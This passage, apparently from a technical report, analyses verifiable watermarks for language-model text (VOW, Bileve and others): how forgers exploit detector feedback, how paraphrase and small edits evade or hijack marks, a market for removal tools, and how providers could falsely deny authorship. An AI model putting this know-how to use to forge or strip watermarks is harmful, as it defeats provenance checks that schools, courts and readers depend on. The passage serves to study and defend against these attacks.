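| Silent omission | The service cannot cover it up with false positives | Leaving out the mark |
| Reading submitted texts | The service sees only blinded pairs | Learning who asks, when, and the text's approximate length |
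| Evasion | Nothing | Paraphrasing and other edits |
| Forgery | The requester gets exact feedback, which helps a forger | Assembling text that passes |
| Probing | The service cannot see what a requester is testing | Submitting many variants unnoticed |
| False complaint | The requester cannot fake a valid transcript | Blaming the service for an invalid reply she invented |

VOW improves the earlier test for omitted marks because the provider can neither recognise the auditor's samples nor falsify the result. However, the provider may still have treated the auditor's account differently when it generated the samples.

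The provider's control of the key is a harder problem to solve. The April version presented VOW as a way for customers to check that they were getting the expensive model they had paid for. But a provider that substitutes a cheaper model can put the expensive model's mark on the cheaper model's output. The customer would then get a positive result, a valid proof and a transcript that satisfies any arbitrator. To rule this out, she would have to know that the provider uses the key only in the system it has declared, and the protocol gives her no way to verify that.

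The same gap would let an employee with the key frame a customer by producing a marked text, because VOW would correctly report the mark.

### Choosing a convenient excerpt

The requester can also mislead people with honest results. Suppose a student writes 1,800 tokens of an essay herself and has a marked model write the other 200. If half of her own tokens and 70 per cent of the model's are green, the whole essay has 1,040 green tokens out of 2,000. Unmarked text would score at least that high about 4 per cent of the time, so the test is negative. The model's 200 tokens include 140 green ones and test positive on their own.

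A teacher who submits only that passage gets a positive result, and the student gets a negative one by submitting the whole essay. Both results are correct, and both transcripts pass all four checks. The checks ensure that the requester tested every pair in the text she presents, but not that it is the right text. A reviewer needs the essay as the student handed it in and the school's rule for choosing passages, which the school must have adopted before anyone ran a test.

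A requester can similarly manipulate the result through her choice of setup record. If a provider has 60 monthly keys, as in the earlier example, she can try all 60 records and present the one that gave a positive result, or get a negative result for marked text by choosing the wrong month. The transcript identifies the record she used but not the others she tried.

An ordinary detection service could reveal that she had submitted the same essay 60 times, but a VOW service cannot link those queries to one essay. The reviewer could instead require a result for every record that might apply, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

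### Forgery through detector feedback

The April version listed unforgeability as one of VOW's three goals. Luan and colleagues argued there that a forger would have to learn the colours of common phrases in advance, about 97 billion of them by their estimate. They also simulated an attacker who had collected more than 100 million tokens of marked text. None of the attacker's 500 forgeries passed, even at a lenient threshold.

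That argument left out forgers who query the detector while writing. If the detector gives exact feedback, a forger without the key can use it to assemble text that passes. The revised version reports that this attack succeeded against all three detectors tested, and it replaces unforgeability with transferable evidence as the third goal.

The forgery is consistent with the soundness theorem, because the text does have too many green tokens to be a chance result and the service did apply its key correctly. The forger can even obtain a valid transcript for the text. The provider would need evidence from outside the watermark, such as a complete log, to show that its model never wrote the text.

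How much this weakens a positive result depends on who could have queried the detector and why. A company that audits its own old reports has little reason to suspect that an employee spent hours forging a watermark in one of them. A positive result on an anonymous libel is weaker evidence, because a rival or a disgruntled customer would have a motive to forge the provider's watermark.

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes making forgery harder by adding random noise to the detector's score, so that an attacker learns little from how the score responds to a small change in the text. The detector derives the noise from the text and a secret key, so repeating a query gives the same noisy score and the attacker cannot average the noise away. In one test, this lowered the detector's accuracy only from 98.2 to 97.2 per cent. But VOW cannot use this defence,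 because any reply that deviated from the correct value would fail the proof.

Another design could hide the individual colours and prove only whether the text passes, much as Adelsbach and Sadeghi did for images. To keep the text private as well, the two parties would need a more general form of secure computation, which the April version rejected as too slow to be practical. Even with this design, a forger could learn something from each yes-or-no answer.

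### Private queries and monitoring for abuse

A service that reads its queries can look for somebody who submits hundreds of slightly different versions of one text. Blinding the queries hides this warning sign from the service. It protects a forger's drafts as well as a newspaper's leaked document, and the service cannot remove it for only one of them.

The service can still monitor the traffic. An honest audit needs one batch per text, whereas a forger who relies on feedback has to wait for each answer before choosing the next query, so a long series of small requests from one account would look suspicious. The service could require large batches, but it could not check that a large batch came from a real text.

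Pang and colleagues recommend query limits, identity checks and monitoring for unusual behaviour, all of which are compatible with VOW. Davidson and colleagues also suggest rate limits or regular key changes, because each answer makes the secret key slightly easier for an attacker to recover. But even after about a trillion evaluations, the security level would fall only from 128 bits to 108, and an attack would still require an extremely large amount of computation.

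A simple cap on requests slows honest users as well as forgers. If the service allows ten requests a day, a forger who needs 300 successive requests will take a month, and a school with 500 essays to check will take 50 days. Under the EU's Code, a cap could not apply to schools, journalists or researchers.

A delay would distinguish the school from the forger better than a cap. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, point out that an attacker can spread prepared queries over many accounts, but must make queries that depend on earlier answers one after another. Suppose the service accepts any number of texts during the day and answers them all overnight. The school would have its 500 results the next morning, while the forger would need 300 nights, however many accounts he had. The delay would do less to stop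 someone who could prepare all his questions in advance, and it would inconvenience an editor with a deadline.

The other obvious reply is to restrict access, as Anthropic does with its own detector. A provider has fewer potential forgers to worry about if there are fewer requesters and their accounts carry their names. An approved organisation could also do the monitoring that the service cannot. For example, a university might send all its queries through one office, which would see the essays and notice if a member of staff kept submitting variants. Staff would have to trust that office with the text, but not the AI company.

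VOW helps with the usual objection to restricted access, which is that an accused student cannot check the result. The university can give her the transcript, and she can run the four checks on her own computer without an account or the provider's permission. To test her older essays, she still needs somebody with access to run the queries.

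## Users who edit, erase or counterfeit the mark

VOW and PVMark hold the provider to its declared test, but they cannot control what a user does to a marked text before anyone tests it. A student may want to erase the mark, while someone with a grudge against the provider may keep it and change what the text says. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported that researchers had found the marks easy to remove and possible to copy. It is hard to prevent both erasure and malicious alteration, because a mark that survives harmless edits also survives malicious ones.

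### Genuine output with a few words changed

*Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a watermark meant to counter malicious users and describes an attack on genuine marked output. The attacker changes a few words of a harmless answer to make it offensive, and the answer still tests positive. He does not need the key, and he does not have to build a text from detector feedback or get the model to repeat somebody else's. In one example, a few replacements turned a model's odd but harmless list comparing people with cats into one that insulted women. The watermark score fell only from z = 10.9 to 10.5, still above the threshold of 6.

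A single word can be enough. Suppose a marked model writes a 300-token answer about childhood illnesses that includes this sentence:

"Parents should vaccinate their children against measles."

Somebody inserts one word near the start of the answer and posts the result as the model's advice:

"Parents should not vaccinate their children against measles."

Suppose 210 of the 300 tokens are green, which gives z = 6.9. Suppose also that each token's colour depends on the two preceding tokens, as in VOW. Inserting one token then removes two context-token pairs and creates three new ones. Even if both lost pairs were green and all three new ones are red, 208 of 301 tokens are green and z is 6.6, far above a threshold of 4. The attacker could replace about 40 scattered tokens before the expected z fell below 4.

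A signature check protects the provider when a user inserts text into the model's output, because the insertion makes the signature invalid. But the check gives the same result for text that has nothing to do with the model. A two-level detector, such as Bileve's, tries to distinguish altered output from unrelated text.

| Detector | Unchanged answer | "not" inserted | Comma inserted | Whole answer paraphrased |
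|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust watermark test | Positive | Positive | Positive | Probably negative |
| Signature check | Valid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Two-level detector | Valid | Model output, since altered | Model output, since altered | Probably "another source" |

None of the three distinguishes an edit that reverses the advice from a harmless change to a comma. They respond to changes in wording, and even a small one can greatly change the meaning.

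### How Bileve combines two marks

Bileve puts a fine-grained signature and a coarser statistical signal into the same text. The provider's software works as follows:

1. The model writes 44 tokens, and the software signs a hash of them with a private key. The signature has 256 bits.
2. For the next token, the software ranks the whole vocabulary, using the model's probabilities and a sequence of random numbers fixed in advance.
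3. It writes the highest-ranked token that hashes to the next bit of the signature.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until 256 tokens carry the whole signature.

The random numbers also influence the first 44 tokens, so the coarse signal runs through all 300.

The detector first checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is invalid, the detector measures how well the text fits the random sequence:

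d = (1/T) Σₜ log(1 − ξₜ(wₜ))

Here T is the number of tokens, wₜ is the token at position t, and ξₜ(wₜ) is the number between 0 and 1 that the sequence gives that token at that position. The ranking favours tokens with numbers near 1, which make d strongly negative. Unrelated text averages about −1.

The detector then repeats the calculation with 100 fresh random sequences. It attributes the text to the model if the real sequence fits better than all of them, which should happen by chance about one time in 101. To lower the false-positive rate to 1 in 100,000, it would need about 100,000 fresh sequences per test.

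Together, the tests give five outcomes.

| Signature | Fit with the random sequence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Not tested, because the provider raises no doubts | The model wrote the text |
| Valid | Poor in one part of the text | Somebody replaced words without breaking the signature |
| Valid | Good throughout | The model probably wrote the suspicious text, and its safeguards need work |
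| Invalid | Good overall | The model wrote the text, and somebody altered it |
| Invalid | Poor | The text comes from another source |

The second outcome is possible because a replacement token may happen to hash to the same bit as the original.

### Bileve's results and weaknesses

Zhou and colleagues tested Bileve on OPT-1.3B, the small model from the green-red experiments. Bileve detected every unedited marked text and flagged no unmarked ones. After random insertions, deletions and replacements affecting 10 per cent of the tokens, it still detected at least 99.8 per cent of the marked texts, while a signature on its own detected none.

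The quality of Bileve's writing is less impressive. GPT-4 Turbo gave its answers an average of 16 on a 100-point scale modelled on that of Fairoze and colleagues, the same as it gave those of a simpler green-red watermark. Zhou and colleagues report that human evaluation found no noticeable loss of quality, but one of their samples contains the phrase "versing normal silence".

The ranking rule probably contributes to this:

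score = R(p) + γR(ξ)

R(p) is the token's rank by probability, R(ξ) is its rank by random number, and γ was 0.001 in the experiments. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the random part can shift a token by up to 50 places. Even if the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9 per cent after "Barack", it ranks only one place above the next token, so another token would usually be chosen. Half of the vocabulary also hashes to the wrong bit at each step. Zhou and colleagues suggest skipping predictable tokens and spreading each bit over several tokens.

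Bileve's protection against small malicious edits is also weaker than it looks. If an attacker replaces one of the 256 tokens that carry the signature, the new token has an even chance of hashing to the right bit and leaving the signature valid. The replacement must also make sense in context, which is why Zhou and colleagues call such attacks rare, but this is a serious obstacle only when the attacker replaces many tokens.

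The test for a poor fit in one part of the text is meant to catch these replacements. In the published example, the fit of the altered fifth of a text went from −2.5 to −1.3, close to what unrelated text would score, so the attack had probably replaced most of that part. Replacing one token in a passage of 60, such as changing "safe" to "deadly" in a recipe, would change the average by only about 0.025, and the test would almost certainly miss it.

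Zhou and colleagues use the same random sequence to make the coarse mark and to test for it, and they give the sequence to everyone who runs the detector. Anyone who has it could write a text that fits it. Without a valid signature, the detector would classify that text as model output that somebody had altered. The provider could prevent this by keeping the sequence secret, but requesters would then again have to trust the provider to run that part of the test. The provider would also have to commit to the sequence in advance, as with a watermarking key.

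A harmless edit can also help a dishonest provider avoid blame. Suppose a model writes a libel and a newspaper changes only the quotation marks to match its house style. Bileve would report altered output, and the provider could blame the newspaper for the libel. The newspaper would need the original response to defend itself.

Luan and colleagues have since tested RDF, the watermark on which Bileve's coarse signal is modelled, though not Bileve itself. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent, RDF's detector caught 88 per cent of unedited 200-token texts. It took 24 seconds to test a 500-token text, because it too compares the text with many random sequences.

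### A signature that tolerates edits

Song and Shahabi argue that unforgeability in existing schemes is too limited to be compatible with useful robustness. They analyse a design that signs one block of text and hides the signature in the next. An error-correcting code lets the signature survive some edits to the second block, but any change to the first invalidates it. As in Fairoze and colleagues' scheme, the guarantee against forgery covers only the first block.

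They propose looking for a robust digital signature, which would remain valid after mild edits while preventing anyone from producing a valid signature for a substantially different text. They conjecture that such signatures can be built from ideas behind secure sketches, a technique for recovering an original fingerprint scan from a slightly different one. They give no construction and leave open whether a watermark can resist removal by someone who holds the detection key.

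Lin, Song, Shahabi and colleagues have since based a watermark on robust signatures, though it works poorly when text is inserted. Even an ideal robust signature would accept a text whose meaning had been reversed by changing one word, because the edited text is still close to the original. The scheme can also recover the model's own wording, which would help more here because a reader could find the changed word and judge whether it mattered.

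### How much editing a watermark survives

Luan and colleagues edited marked texts in two ways and retested them. In the milder attack, a small language model replaced 30 per cent of eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, with synonyms. In the stronger attack, either GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, paraphrased the whole text.

| Watermark | Detected after synonym replacement | Detected after paraphrase |
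|---|---|---|
| VOW (two tokens of context) | Over 85%, given enough tokens | Under 10% |
| Two common green-red schemes | Over 85%, given enough tokens | Not reliably |
| UPV | Over 85%, given enough tokens | Not reliably |
| RDF | Under 70% | Not reliably |
| Fairoze and colleagues' signature | Detection fails | Detection fails |

These results use a nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent, except those for UPV and the signature scheme, which have no adjustable error rate. That is a thousand times the rate in VOW's main experiments. A school that wanted very few false accusations would need a lower rate, and would therefore detect even fewer of the edited texts.

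An edit does more damage when each token's colour depends on more of the preceding tokens. Replacing a word disturbs two colours if the context is one token long, and five if it is four. VOW therefore kept more of its signal with one token of context than with four, but it detected fewer than 10 per cent of paraphrased texts at every context length tested.

After GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the marked texts, UPV's detection rate approached zero as the detector examined more tokens. For all the schemes whose scores Luan and colleagues plotted, paraphrased and unmarked texts had heavily overlapping scores, so moving the threshold would mostly replace missed texts with false accusations.

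These experiments did not include SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's watermark. Anthropic accepts that heavy rewriting can remove its mark entirely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*.

### The market in watermark removers

Developers began offering tools to remove Claude's watermark within days of its announcement in August 2026. The Next Web reports that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60 per cent in a week. Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, built the first version of the most popular tool in about five hours. The tool soon had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Meyer says he supports attribution but objects to a mark that treats authorship as all or nothing.

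Almost none of the developers could show that their tools worked. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), which summarises Bleeping Computer's reporting, explains that nobody could verify the claims because Anthropic had not released a detector. Many of the tools removed metadata or hidden characters. Anthropic says its text watermark adds no hidden characters, so removing them would leave the watermark intact.

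Removing the actual mark requires substantial rewriting. SC Media reported that Meyer and other developers admitted their tools could not yet do this. The Next Web later reported that Meyer's tool does rewrite the text, but does not guarantee that the watermark is gone.

A seller can at least show that a remover works on an image. Once the remover has stripped out the signed metadata, Anthropic's public file checker, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, should find none. A student could not learn from this whether the remover works on her essay.

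The paraphrasing results make it plausible that a thorough rewriting tool would remove the mark, though they do not show that any particular product rewrites enough to do so. A developer could test his product on SynthID-Text using Google's published code and his own key, but Anthropic's settings may differ from the ones he tests.

A convincing trial would need an approved organisation to test the same Claude texts before and after the tool processed them. If only 60 of 100 texts tested positive beforehand, 100 negatives afterwards would be evidence of at most 60 removals. The trial would also have to measure how much meaning survived, since a tool could remove any watermark by replacing the text with something else.

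Most people cannot run this trial because Anthropic restricts access to its detector. Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University told Business Insider that a public detector would let anyone check AI-generated content, but would also help people build removal tools. The restriction therefore slows down competent developers of these tools, but it also makes useless tools harder to expose. A student who trusts a tool that strips only hidden characters may hand in an essay with the watermark intact.

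A tool that rewrites the text may leave a different mark. Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde notes that if a removal tool uses AI to regenerate text, its provider may have to mark the new output. A school could then get a negative result from Anthropic's detector and a positive one from another company's.

Roussinov also says that the AI Act does not expressly ban third parties from removing watermarks. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, disagrees that Meyer's tool destroys Article 50, because people have long made software to strip metadata and watermarks. The Act's marking duties fall on providers, not on the public.

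### Negative results and false denials

The strength of a negative result as evidence depends on whether the text has been edited. Suppose an editor thinks it equally likely that a human or a marked model wrote an anonymous 200-token article, and she knows that nobody has altered it. VOW detects 99.4 per cent of unedited marked texts of this length, so a negative result lowers the probability that the model wrote the article from 50 to about 0.6 per cent.

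If everyone who used the model for this purpose paraphrased its output, VOW would detect fewer than 10 per cent of marked texts, even at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. After a negative result, the probability that the model wrote the article would still be at least 47 per cent.

Someone who wants a negative result can also improve the odds by submitting a short excerpt, since VOW detected only 93.6 per cent of unedited texts at 100 tokens. A negative result, even when honestly reported, shows only that the detector did not find enough of the mark in the submitted wording under the key it used. Bileve's conclusion that such a text "comes from another source" goes too far, because thoroughly paraphrased output would give the same result.

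A dishonest provider can exploit this uncertainty. Suppose its model writes a libellous article, somebody publishes it unchanged, and the provider falsely reports that it found no watermark. If the person who prompted the model later confesses, the provider can reply that he must have edited the text, since its report would look the same if he had. The popularity of watermark removers makes this excuse more believable, even if the removers do not work.

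Even under VOW or PVMark, the provider could leave out the mark or use an undeclared key when it generates the article. The test would then correctly return a negative result with a valid proof, and the provider could still blame that result on editing.

The provider could not blame a negative result on editing if the original response survived and matched the published article. A conversation record signed by both sides, as in VCT, would let a court compare the two word for word. No such comparison would be possible for an anonymous article with no surviving original. Even if the texts matched, the provider might say that its detector had missed the mark by chance. At VOW's detection rate for 200-token texts, that would happen about once in 170 tests, and the chance of three independent misses in a row would be less than one in four million.
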